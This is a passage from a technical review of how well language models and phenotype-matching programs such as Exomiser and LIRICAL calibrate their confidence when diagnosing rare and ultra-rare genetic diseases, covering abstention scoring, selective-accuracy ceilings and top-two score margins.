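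Qin and colleagues tried to lower a model's confidence on unusual cases. They asked the model to rate how typical each case was, from 0 to 1, and multiplied its stated confidence by e^(typicality − 1). A fully typical case keeps its confidence, while 90% confidence in a case with a typicality of 0.5 becomes about 55%. For GPT-3.5 on United States exam questions, this cut the calibration error from 0.35 to 0.08. The model was right about half the time, so lowering its confidence towards 50% was enough to improve calibration. The adjusted confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUROC going from 0.55 to 0.53.

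### Why seldom-seen facts invite confident errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why a model would state something false about a subject that rarely appears in its training text. They start with the base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a large body of text. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

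Suppose the training text has 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. Alan Turing's estimate is that the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new, so about one in five further birthday statements would concern a person absent from the training text. The model has learned that such statements contain a date, so it writes one, but for these people it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. A base model that imitates its training text well should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) set out an earlier version of this result, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers.

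Their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. With s = 0.20, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms come to about 0.02, so the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. A model can get below 0.18 only by being miscalibrated, for example by always answering "I don't know".

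Calibration in this theorem concerns the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, not the percentages it states. A calibrated base model could give each of the 365 dates the same small probability, and anyone who read those probabilities would see that it was guessing. But the sentence it writes contains one date and no sign of doubt. This may partly explain why word probabilities predict errors better than stated confidence does.

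The argument fits rare diseases only partly. Many of them appear in dozens of papers, although a detail such as how often patients have a cleft palate may appear only once. Diagnosis also doesn't depend only on recall, because a model can reason from what a gene does to the symptoms a fault in it would cause. The theorem gives a reason to expect more errors where there is little literature, but it cannot give an error rate for a particular disease.

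### Rewarding "I don't know"

The theorem does not apply to the chatbots that doctors use, which have had further training. Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, since a program could avoid them by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know". They say confident errors persist because of how developers grade models. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. When "I don't know" gets no credit, a guess with a 5% chance of being right still scores 0.05 points on average.

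They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points.

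Under this rule with t = 0.9, GPT-6 Sol would have scored about −0.76 points per case if it had answered all 915 hard cases, because 17.6% of its answers were wrong. If it had answered only when its stated confidence was 90% or more, it would have scored about +0.08, slightly better than never answering. The margin is small because 91% of those answers were right, just above the threshold. If only 80% of the ones on rare diseases were right, each of these would lose a point on average, but the total could still be positive.

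The rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model still needs a good estimate of p. A model that is right 82% of the time when it reports 98% confidence will answer questions on which it should abstain.

### Can training teach a model to abstain?

Kalai and colleagues expect better grading to lead to better-behaved models, and some training results support them. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on general-knowledge questions with an equivalent scoring rule. Before this training, when the model was only told the threshold, it answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong, for an average score of −0.14. Four versions of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the points it earns, raised the score to between −0.03 and +0.01. Always abstaining scores 0. The differences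 between the versions were inconclusive.

Terven and colleagues got better results by training a separate copy of the model to judge the answers, using 8,000 answers they had marked right or wrong. They compared this selector with a simpler filter based on the original model's recalibrated estimate of the probability that its answer was true. The selector raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, with no further training, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and it scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

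TypeSafe AI, a software company, trained its model Jev to return only a probability for each option, rewarding it when the probabilities matched observed frequencies. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that Jev's calibration error on exam questions was 0.06, against 0.15 for GPT-6 Sol. On hard published cases, Jev's AUROC was only 0.65, and the answers it rated at least 90% likely were right 76% of the time.

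Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models that answer questions about medical images. They had each model answer a question ten times and used the share of right answers as the target for its stated confidence. They repeated this with the image blacked out, to train the model to lower its confidence when it had less information. Average calibration error fell by 60% or more. On the hardest set, where the models were right only 20–24% of the time, MedGemma-4B's calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.18, but its AUROC was 0.51. Its stated confidence was now closer to its low accuracy on that set, but it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Every other method they tried was also close to chance at distinguishing them.

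Low accuracy does not always ruin the ranking, as Qwen2.5-VL-32B's results on ultra-rare diseases showed. But training a selector for rare diseases would require thousands of solved cases similar to those it will be used on, and existing collections have none for most of these diseases.

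## Sixteen language-model set-ups on patient records sorted by rarity

Unlike the exam-style tests, Jiang and colleagues' August 2026 experiment scored patients separately by how rare their disease is, so it is the most direct test so far of whether a language model's confidence stays calibrated where it has little data.

They drew 2,000 patient records at random from the Phenopacket Store, 939 of them from patients with ultra-rare diseases.

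Each model received only the HPO terms for the findings the patient had, such as seizures or short stature. It had to rank five candidate diseases, named in its own words, and state a confidence for each. A separate program linked each name to the nearest entry in OMIM, the catalogue of genetic diseases. The first answer counted as right if its OMIM entry was the patient's confirmed diagnosis.

Eight of the sixteen set-ups were small open models, released in 2024 or early 2025, that a hospital could run on its own computers. They have 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Five more were open models with extra medical training. The last three used DeepSeek-V4, a far larger family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One was the Flash version, and the other two were the Pro version with and without step-by-step reasoning. The test did not include the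 strongest closed models of late 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Accuracy

| Set-up | Recall@1, less rare | Recall@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Small open models** | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| BioMistral-7B | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 32.9% | 1.4% |
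| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| **Models with medical training** | | |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 36.5% | 3.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 35.6% | 4.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 40.5% | 6.7% |
| **DeepSeek-V4** | | |
| Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |

Seven of the eight small models put the right disease first for 33–41% of the less rare patients, but none did so for more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. Medical training alone did not help much. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of the Llama-3.1-8B type of model, scored one point lower than Llama on ultra-rare diseases. Size made more difference, since the DeepSeek models were several times as accurate as most of the others on ultra-rare diseases but only slightly more accurate on the less rare ones.

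The gain from reasoning is smaller than it appears in the table. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached its output limit on some of the hardest cases and returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases. On the cases that both versions answered, reasoning added 1.9 points. If the 90 missing patients count as wrong, the score with reasoning falls from 22.4% to about 20%.

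Accuracy also falls within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right for 45.8% of patients whose disease affects 1 to 9 people per 100,000, 18.2% of those at 1 to 9 per million, and 0.4% of those below one per million, or about three of 703 patients. Almost all its correct answers in the ultra-rare group were for the most common diseases in that group.

Jiang and colleagues' matching program correctly diagnosed 25.6% of these patients even after the lenient correction for leakage, so at least some of them could be diagnosed from their findings.

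### Is the fall real?

A model could name the right disease and still be marked wrong if the linking program did not recognise the name. Ultra-rare diseases often have long or numbered names, so this alone could have lowered accuracy on them. When Jiang and colleagues tested the linker on synonyms missing from its list, it found the right entry for 49.9% of less rare diseases and 39.6% of ultra-rare ones. They then made the very generous assumption that the linker had rejected right answers from the best small model at the same rate. That raises the model's ultra-rare accuracy from 4.6% to 11.6% (4.6/0.396). The same correction would raise its less rare accuracy from 39% to 79%, so the gap would remain.

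Scores change little when a model gets credit for the right disease anywhere in its list of five. The small models' scores on ultra-rare diseases rise to between 2% and 8%, and most of their scores on less rare diseases stay near 40%.

How accuracy is averaged has a much larger effect. About 35% of the less rare patients have neurofibromatosis type 1, so a model that recognised only that disease would still score about 35%. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases barely changed, at 1.3–4.9%. The fall in accuracy from less rare to ultra-rare diseases therefore shrank from 9–25-fold to about 2–6-fold.

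The average over patients is closer to what a clinic would see, because a few diseases account for most people with a rare disease. But the mix of patients in this collection depends on which cases doctors published and curators entered, and no clinic would see one neurofibromatosis patient for every two others. The average over diseases better reflects how many diseases a model can recognize. By that measure, the small models did badly even on most of the less rare diseases, and the 40% comes mostly from a handful of well-known ones.

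Comparisons between test collections show the same pattern. In the studies that Nguyen and colleagues pooled, the best plain language models scored 64.5% on the Chinese Rare Disease List and 20–24% on the Phenopacket Store. Only 1.7% of the diseases on the Chinese list affect fewer than one person in a million. But that list covers just 66 diseases, and how well known the diseases are probably explains part of the difference here too.

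### Stated confidence and word probabilities

Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a calibration error of 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. Errors this large suggest that the model was overconfident at every level. If so, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or roughly 83% on the less rare group and 77% on the ultra-rare one. Its confidence fell by about six points while its accuracy fell by 36. These figures are approximate, partly because Jiang and colleagues used a slightly looser rule for counting answers as correct when they measured calibration.

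A system can be well calibrated overall and still score poorly on patients with ultra-rare diseases. Suppose 100 patients have identical findings, 95 of them with a common condition and five with an ultra-rare one. An ideal system names the common condition at 95% confidence every time. Scored only on the five, it has an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 0.95, although its confidence was right for the doctor, who cannot know in advance which patients are the five. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, however, was overconfident on patients with less rare diseases too, so its percentages would have been wrong for any mixture of the two groups.

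On ultra-rare diseases, some models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than others'. The AUROC was close to chance for Llama-3.1-8B (0.51) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.57), but it was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.905 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Even 0.905 was of limited use, partly because the models tend to repeat the same few percentages. Across the small models that Jiang and colleagues examined most closely, stated confidence took only 5 to 14 different values, so a hospital could not pick out the most confident 10% of answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest usable cut-off let through 92% of patients. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave its highest confidence to 140 of the 901 ultra-rare patients for whom it returned usable answers. About 16% of those 140 answers were right, nearly four times its average accuracy, but a doctor who trusted them would still usually have been misled.

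The probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave to its own words performed worse. On less rare diseases, the average word probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79. On ultra-rare diseases the AUROC was 0.36, with the whole confidence interval below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. A hospital that tested this signal on patients with less rare diseases would have had good reason to adopt it, but would then have been misled on patients with ultra-rare ones.

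In exam tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, word probabilities had predicted errors better than stated confidence did. The difference may come from what the model has to write. An exam answer is a single letter, so its probability mostly reflects the choice between options, whereas the probability of a disease name several words long also depends on how familiar the name is. A model may give a high probability to a famous syndrome that is wrong and a low one to an obscure syndrome that is correct, because it has seldom seen the words of the obscure name together. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

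### The accuracy ceiling

Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the small models on ultra-rare diseases, gives the right diagnosis as its first answer for 46 of every 1,000 patients with such diseases. If a hospital wants it to answer for only 100 of those 1,000 patients, its selective accuracy can be at most 46%, even if its confidence scores rank every right answer above every wrong one.

The ceiling follows from counting. Let N be the number of patients, R the number of right first answers and A the number of patients answered. The answered group cannot contain more right answers than it has patients, or more than exist in total:

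right answers among those answered ≤ min(A, R)

Dividing both sides by A gives selective accuracy on the left and min(1, R/A) on the right. Since the base accuracy p is R/N and the coverage c is A/N, R/A equals p/c, so

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c)

Recalibration changes only the confidence score for each answer, so the number of right answers stays at 46. Word probabilities, asking the model several times, and any statistical guarantee applied to the same answers cannot increase that number either.

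The hospital could get more reliable answers by using a more accurate model, accepting a list of five diagnoses instead of only the first, or having the model answer for fewer patients. Llama-3.1-8B's list includes the right disease for 8.4% of ultra-rare patients, so accepting the list raises its highest possible accuracy at 10% coverage from 46% to 84%. Four of the eight small models still could not reach 50%. To be right at least half the time on the first diagnosis, the small models could answer for at most 1.5% to 9.2% of ultra-rare patients, depending on the model, even with perfect confidence scores.

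Jiang and colleagues turn the rule into a test that a hospital can run before it compares any confidence scores. To reach a selective accuracy of τ at coverage c, a system needs a base accuracy of at least τ × c. For 80% accuracy on a tenth of patients, it needs at least 8%. The three DeepSeek set-ups pass and all thirteen smaller models fail, though Baichuan-M2-32B comes close at 7.6%. For 80% accuracy on a quarter of patients, a system needs at least 20%, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning passes. If its missing answers count as wrong, it passes by less than one percentage point.

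Passing the test shows only that the target is arithmetically possible. If the hospital asks Llama-3.1-8B to answer 2–3% of ultra-rare patients, the ceiling rises to 100%, because its 46 right answers outnumber the 20 or 30 patients it has to answer. But the answers selected by its stated confidence are right about 11% of the time, or for roughly three patients in 25. Jiang and colleagues applied the test to 29 combinations of a system and a disease group, including matching programs and tools for linking disease names. With a target of 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, 22 passed. In 15 of those, the system's own confidence was fine-grained enough to check, and 10 of the 15 reached the target.

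The three DeepSeek set-ups gave the most favourable results in the experiment. Among the 10% of ultra-rare patients on whom each set-up was most confident, 69–79% of answers were right, compared with a base accuracy of 16–22%. But many patients shared the same stated confidence, and these figures assume that the right answers came first within each tie. With ties broken at random, only one of the three set-ups still reached 50%.

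The result also depended on detailed records. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, as they had for their matching program, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning off fell from 18.6% to 5.6% on ultra-rare diseases. At that accuracy, at most 56% of its most confident tenth of answers could have been right, but only 21.5% were. With half the findings deleted, 12.9% of the most confident tenth were right. This test is harsher than ordinary missing data, since real records lack ordinary findings as well as distinctive ones. Still, doctors have the fewest findings at a first appointment, when they might most want a suggestion.

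### Few patients or few papers?

A language model learns about diseases from text, so the number of people with a disease can affect it only indirectly, through how much doctors have written about the disease or through some other way in which ultra-rare diseases differ, such as being newly described or closely resembling one another. Jiang and colleagues and the developers of RareArena disagree about whether the amount of writing accounts for the whole fall.

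Chen and colleagues tested ten models on RareArena and found that accuracy correlated with how often a disease appears in PubMed, not with how rare it is. The best model, GPT-4o, had a Recall@1 of 33.1% on the screening task and 64.2% on the confirmation task.

Jiang and colleagues object that a collection of published reports is a poor place to look for an effect of prevalence. The objection has some force, but it also partly supports the idea that the fall comes from a lack of published writing about a disease. If the fall disappears among diseases that doctors have written up, that is a plausible cause. The Phenopacket Store also consists of published cases, so the two collections differ less than the objection implies.

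Jiang and colleagues tried to hold exposure fixed by using the number of patients with each disease in the Phenopacket Store as a stand-in for the attention the disease had received. Among diseases with the same number of patients, accuracy per disease was 15.1 percentage points higher for less rare diseases than for ultra-rare ones, compared with 15.9 points without the control. When they paired diseases one to one, the gap was 16.9 points, though 13 pairs are too few to detect a gap smaller than about 12 points. All seven models were more accurate on the less rare diseases in both analyses.

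The number of patients in the collection is a weak stand-in for a model's familiarity with a disease. Two diseases can each have 20 patients in the collection while one appears in thousands of papers and the other only in the few papers that supplied those patients. Matching on patient count would treat the two as equally familiar. Since less rare diseases usually have more papers, this error would leave a gap between rarer and less rare diseases even if prevalence had no effect of its own. PubMed counts, which Chen and colleagues used, would be a better control for the same patients.

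Jiang and colleagues also argue that the language models must be failing to use evidence they are given, because their matching program succeeds on the same findings. This does not settle the matter either, because the program can compare the findings with a written profile of every disease, while the model has to have learned the profile from its training text. Groza and colleagues found little overlap between models' and experts' lists of findings, which suggests that the models often had not learned it.

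A training experiment gives more direct evidence for exposure. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINT, which gives a small language model some of the knowledge of a second model also trained on images of patients' faces. For each of 6,522 patients, the second model identified the ten most likely and ten least likely diseases. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2-3B, a text-only model, to prefer the likely ones.

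MINT was tested on 5,980 clinical notes that a program wrote from Phenopacket Store records. It scored 47.6% on the 1,638 notes about 72 diseases from its training set, where the original model had scored 3.4%, and 7.0% on the 4,342 notes about 396 other diseases. Wang and colleagues found that 377 of those 396 diseases never appeared in the lists of likely and unlikely diseases, so the training taught the model almost nothing about them.

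The unseen diseases were probably harder, but most of MINT's fall seems to come from what it had trained on. A rough check comes from a version of the model that looked up disease descriptions and had no training on these patients. Its accuracy roughly halved, from 26.5% on the first group of notes to 13.8% on the second, while MINT's fell almost sevenfold. MINT had a short burst of extra training on labelled patients, which is not the same as training on more or fewer papers. The result shows that exposure can produce a fall this steep, but not that exposure explains the fall in the prevalence data.

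None of the four measures that Wang and colleagues used concerns confidence, but one is relevant to it. More than 99% of MINT's replies were usable lists of real disease names, for unseen diseases as well as familiar ones, so a doctor reading them would have had no sign of whether the patient's disease was familiar or unseen. The prompt also required exactly ten diseases every time, so the model could not flag a case as unfamiliar.

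## Exomiser and LIRICAL: programs that match findings to disease profiles

Matching programs compare a patient's HPO terms with written disease profiles, so they need a profile for each disease rather than a set of training cases. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8,297 diseases had profiles in July 2024. A profile can be based on very few patients. *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm* (Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Meckel syndrome type 7, whose profile records a particular heart defect in two of seven patients.

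The HPO vocabulary arranges terms from general to specific, so a program can detect near matches. If a doctor records "cataract" and the profile lists "polar cataract", the program counts a match because a polar cataract is a kind of cataract. Exomiser, which diagnostic laboratories and the UK's health service use, scores closer and more specific matches higher, according to *Computational evaluation of exome sequence data using human and model organism phenotypes*.

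Exomiser ranks genes, and doctors usually run it with the patient's DNA sequence. For each gene, it compares the patient's findings with the human diseases that the gene causes, with mice and zebrafish in which the gene is altered, and with what researchers know about related genes. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* explains that the best match determines the gene's score, from 0 to 1. The animal data can help when doctors have described few or no patients. Exomiser also has a phenotype-only mode, which uses the findings without the DNA.

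### Exomiser against language models

In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues ran Exomiser in phenotype-only mode on 5,213 Phenopacket Store cases covering 378 diseases and gave the same findings to seven language models. Exomiser ranked the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%. The figures for the best language model, the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-preview, were 23.6% and 36.8%. Exomiser also led in every group when they sorted the cases by number of recorded findings, including the 1,805 cases with the fewest.

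The scoring counted closely related diseases as one. Findings alone cannot distinguish geleophysic dysplasia type 2 from types 1 and 3, so an answer of "geleophysic dysplasia" earned full credit for any of them. This rule applied to both Exomiser and the language models.

The 12-point lead is weak evidence about current models. Several of the researchers helped to build Exomiser, and the disease profiles draw on some of the same publications as the test cases. Language models have also improved since 2024. When Jiang and colleagues ran Exomiser on their own sample, it ranked the right gene first for 21.2% of patients with less rare diseases and 13.3% of those with ultra-rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning named the right disease for 22.4% of the ultra-rare group. The two scores are not directly comparable, since Exomiser's task was to pick one gene out of about 20,000, but they give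 no reason to think that Exomiser is still ahead.

The better argument for matching programs is that their accuracy depends less on rarity. After the lenient correction for overlap, Jiang and colleagues' own matching program was right for 34.0% of patients whose disease affects 1 to 9 people per 100,000, 26.7% of those at 1 to 9 per million, and 25.2% of those below one per million. Over the same three groups, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 0.4%.

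### How LIRICAL arrives at a probability

Exomiser's score measures similarity, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. Robinson and colleagues built LIRICAL to give a probability instead. In many patient groups, genetic testing finds a diagnosis for half of patients or fewer, so they wanted doctors to see when the top-ranked candidate was not a good one.

LIRICAL treats each finding as a diagnostic test and calculates its likelihood ratio. This is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, divided by the average share across all other diseases. Suppose a finding occurs in every patient with one disease, in every patient with 13 of the 7,622 other diseases, and in no one else. The average share across the other diseases is 13/7,622, or about 0.17%, so the likelihood ratio for the first disease is 7,622/13, or about 586.

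A finding that does not fit the disease gets a ratio below 1 and counts against that diagnosis. The ratio is 1/100 if the profile has nothing in the same organ system and 1/1,000 if the profile states that patients never have the finding. Robinson and colleagues chose these two values as rules of thumb and did not measure them.

The program then multiplies the ratios and combines the product with a starting chance, the probability of the disease before anyone looks at the findings. With a starting chance p and a combined ratio LR,

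probability = p × LR / (1 − p + p × LR)

LIRICAL gives every disease the same starting probability, 1 divided by the number of diseases with profiles. With 8,000 diseases, that is 1 in 8,000, or odds of 1 to 7,999. A combined likelihood ratio of 8,000 raises the probability to about 50%. A ratio of a million makes the odds about 125 to 1 in favour, or 99.2%, and a ratio of a billion makes them about 125,000 to 1, or 99.9992%.

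Three findings with a ratio of 100 each multiply to a million, so ratios this large are easy to reach. A calibrated program that gives diagnoses a probability of 99.9992% would be wrong only about once in 125,000 cases, so an evaluator would need several hundred thousand solved cases with that probability to check it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that among patients with other diseases, having one finding does not make another more likely. Robinson and colleagues state this assumption, but it often fails because one underlying problem can cause several findings.

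Suppose two findings each occur in every patient with a disease and in 1% of patients with other diseases. Each has a likelihood ratio of 100, and LIRICAL multiplies them to get 10,000. From a starting chance of 1 in 8,000, that gives a probability of 56%. But if the two findings always occur together, 1% of the other patients have both, so the second finding adds no information. The combined ratio should then be 100, which gives a probability of 1.2%.

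The LIRICAL manual includes an example with seven findings whose ratios multiply to about 2 billion. Three of them describe damage to the retina: rod-cone dystrophy (45), macular degeneration (33) and narrowed retinal blood vessels (1.3). If only rod-cone dystrophy counted among the three, the product would be about 49 million. The probability would be above 99.9% in both cases, but the chance of error would be 41 times as large with the smaller product.

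Overlapping findings can also make the program too sure that a disease is wrong. Two related findings that have nothing to do with the disease may each divide its odds by 100. The probabilities therefore tend to be near 0% or 100%. Robinson and colleagues tested LIRICAL on 384 published cases, with DNA data included. The right diagnosis received a probability above 50% in 259 cases, 5% or less in 97, and something in between in only 28. They report an average of 67% for the right diagnosis, but this does not measure calibration because it leaves out the probabilities given to wrong diagnoses.

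When a disease profile lists a finding without a frequency, LIRICAL assumes that every patient with the disease has it. This inflates the likelihood ratio used to calculate the probability. Frequencies are probably missing most often for diseases that doctors have seldom described.

The equal starting chances are also unrealistic. Robinson and colleagues defend them for genome-sequencing projects, where they suspect that the more common genetic diseases are under-represented because doctors recognise them without sequencing. In a family practice, a disease affecting one person in a million would start at about 1 in a million, and a combined ratio of a million would give a probability of 50%, not 99.2%. Beckwith and colleagues let the doctor raise the starting chance for a group of diseases, such as skeletal disorders in a skeletal clinic. This improved the rank of the right diagnosis in tests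 on 787 published cases, but they always raised the correct group, and raising the wrong one can push the right diagnosis down the list.

*CAVaLRi*, a later program, learns from solved cases how much weight to give the findings, the DNA evidence and the family's inheritance pattern. This could reduce the influence of a long list of overlapping findings, although it does not remove the overlap.

Jiang and colleagues ran LIRICAL on the findings of 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Some combined likelihood ratios exceeded 10^29, and the probability was at the top of its scale in 79.8% of cases. Programs that use only findings are right for a much smaller share of such patients, so most of these near-certain answers were probably wrong.

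### The gap between the first two candidates

Robinson and colleagues show LIRICAL's results for a simulated patient with a fault in the gene FBN1, which can cause several diseases. The program gave Marfan syndrome a probability of 100% and Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome 99%, although a patient is very unlikely to have both. The total exceeds 100% because LIRICAL compares each disease with the average of all the others, not with the closest alternative. Its combined ratio for Marfan syndrome is about 6,400 times as large as the one for Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome, but the probabilities barely differ because both are close to 100%.

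The top-two margin is the gap between the scores of the first and second candidates. It is often a better guide than the top score, because part of any score depends on the patient rather than the disease. Suppose one patient has 20 recorded findings, and the best two diseases score 60 and 58. Another has six findings, and the best two score 25 and 15. A cut-off on the top score would favor the first patient's diagnosis, even though its margin is only 2, compared with 10 for the second patient.

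In Jiang and colleagues' own program, the top score mostly reflected the number of matching findings (correlation 0.93). The margin between the top two scores removes whatever they have in common. If each score is b + r, where b is the same for every candidate and r is specific to the disease, the margin is (b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂.

They tested both signals on ultra-rare diseases by endorsing the 10% of patients with the highest value of each.

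| Program | Accuracy on all patients | Best 10% by top score | Best 10% by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, phenotype-only (right gene) | 13.3% | 0–4.3% | 29.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues' program (right disease) | about 25% | 45.8% | 81.0% |

Exomiser's top score gave no usable cut-off. The highest score went to 228 of the 939 patients, so the best 10% (94 patients) all came from this tied group, and their accuracy depended on which 94 a hospital picked. The whole group had only four right answers, so even the luckiest choice could contain no more than four. A likely reason is that a short or general list of findings can match several profiles perfectly. Exomiser also reports a p-value, an estimate of how often a gene would score this well by chance. The 10% of patients with the best p-values had an accuracy of 7.5%, also below the overall 13.3%.

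Exomiser's margin more than doubled the accuracy, to 29.0%, but that is still only about 27 right answers among 94 patients. The confidence interval is wide (17.7% to 42.7%). The result applies only to the phenotype-only mode, because DNA data would break many of the ties.

The margin worked much better for Jiang and colleagues' own program. They also tried subtracting other scores from the top one, and the most useful comparisons were with the next-highest scores. Subtracting the average score of all 8,553 diseases gave an accuracy of only 47.9%, compared with 62.3% for the 100th candidate's score, 74.1% for the 10th's, and 81.0% for the runner-up's.

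Among the patients selected by the margin, the matching program was right for 83.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning was right for 44.0%, so the margin does not simply pick out patients whom any system could diagnose. Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose between the two systems' answers for each patient, but it gained only 0.2 points over the matching program alone.

A clinic should not expect to reach 81.0%. That figure includes only the lenient correction for overlap between profiles and test cases, and the strict correction lowers it to 12.3%. It also depends on detailed records. In a sample of the same patients, deleting the most informative 30% of findings reduced the accuracy of the best 10% from 82.8% to 62.4%, and deleting half reduced it to 39.8%.

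A clinic also cannot apply a cut-off only to patients with ultra-rare diseases, because it does not yet know who they are. With one cut-off for everyone, the program endorsed a diagnosis for 200 of 2,000 patients and was right for 71.0% of them. Of the 58 wrong answers, 15 named a disease close enough to the right one that the same genetic test would probably find it. But in seven of those 15, one disease was dominant and the other recessive, so the family would get wrong advice about the risk to relatives. Another 41 named an unrelated disease.

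A hospital cannot assume that the margin will be a better signal than the top score on another program. For LIRICAL, the better signal depends on which of the program's two numbers the hospital uses. The margin's AUROC was 0.056 higher than the top score's with combined ratios, but 0.281 lower with probabilities. The margin did worse with probabilities because so many of them had reached the top of the scale that the first two were indistinguishable in 28.0% of cases.

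Jiang and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell which signal is better from the scores without confirmed diagnoses. Two hospitals could have identical scores and the same overall accuracy, but the correct answers could be the ones with large margins at one and the ones with high top scores at the other.

### When the right disease is not on the list

A large margin between the top two candidates suggests that the first is better than the second, but both can be wrong. Suppose one patient's disease has a profile, and the best two candidates score 40 and 30. Another patient has the same number of findings but a disease without a profile, and the best two score 15 and 5. The second patient's low scores suggest that no disease on the list fits, but both margins are 10, so a cut-off on the margin treats the two patients alike.

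Jiang and colleagues could not use the patient records to test whether the top score or the margin better detects a missing answer, because the right disease was always on the list. They used other ranking tasks instead. In one, a program matched 300 scientific claims to 5,183 abstracts. They deleted a quarter of the abstracts at random, which left 23.7% of the claims with no relevant abstract. Among the claims that still had one, the margin predicted whether the first abstract was right with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.75 for the top score. The top score was better at predicting whether any relevant abstract remained, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.68 for the margin. Its advantage was larger in a task that linked disease names in medical papers to a catalogue. With a tenth of the catalogue deleted, the top score had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting a missing entry, and the margin had 0.68.

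The top score is a good warning only if a given value means the same thing for every patient, which it does not when scores grow with the number of findings. One remedy is to adjust the score for the amount of evidence in the patient's record. In a text-search version of the catalogue task, with a quarter of the entries deleted, a similar adjustment for the words in the query gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the margin and 0.66 for the unadjusted top score. A matching program could report how much of the patient's record its best candidate explains, but Jiang and colleagues tested the adjustment for missing entries only on text.

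Missing diseases are common, since fewer than half of Orphanet's entries had recorded findings when Groza and colleagues counted them. LIRICAL's starting probabilities add up to 100% across the listed diseases, so they leave no chance that the patient has an unlisted disease.

### Patients with too few findings

Jiang and colleagues' program marked its first answer as confident for 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen recorded findings, but for none of the 217 sampled patients with only one or two. Its first answer was still right for 19.4% of those 217, or about 42 patients, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings.

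This happens because each finding that fits the first candidate better than the second adds to the margin, and one or two findings can seldom add enough. It mainly affects patients at a first appointment, patients who see a generalist, and patients in hospitals that do not routinely record findings in detail. Removing the margin's dependence on the length of the record reduced accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' tests on ultra-rare diseases. The best adjustment based on the patient's findings was 70.7% accurate in the most confident 10%, compared with 81.0% for the margin.

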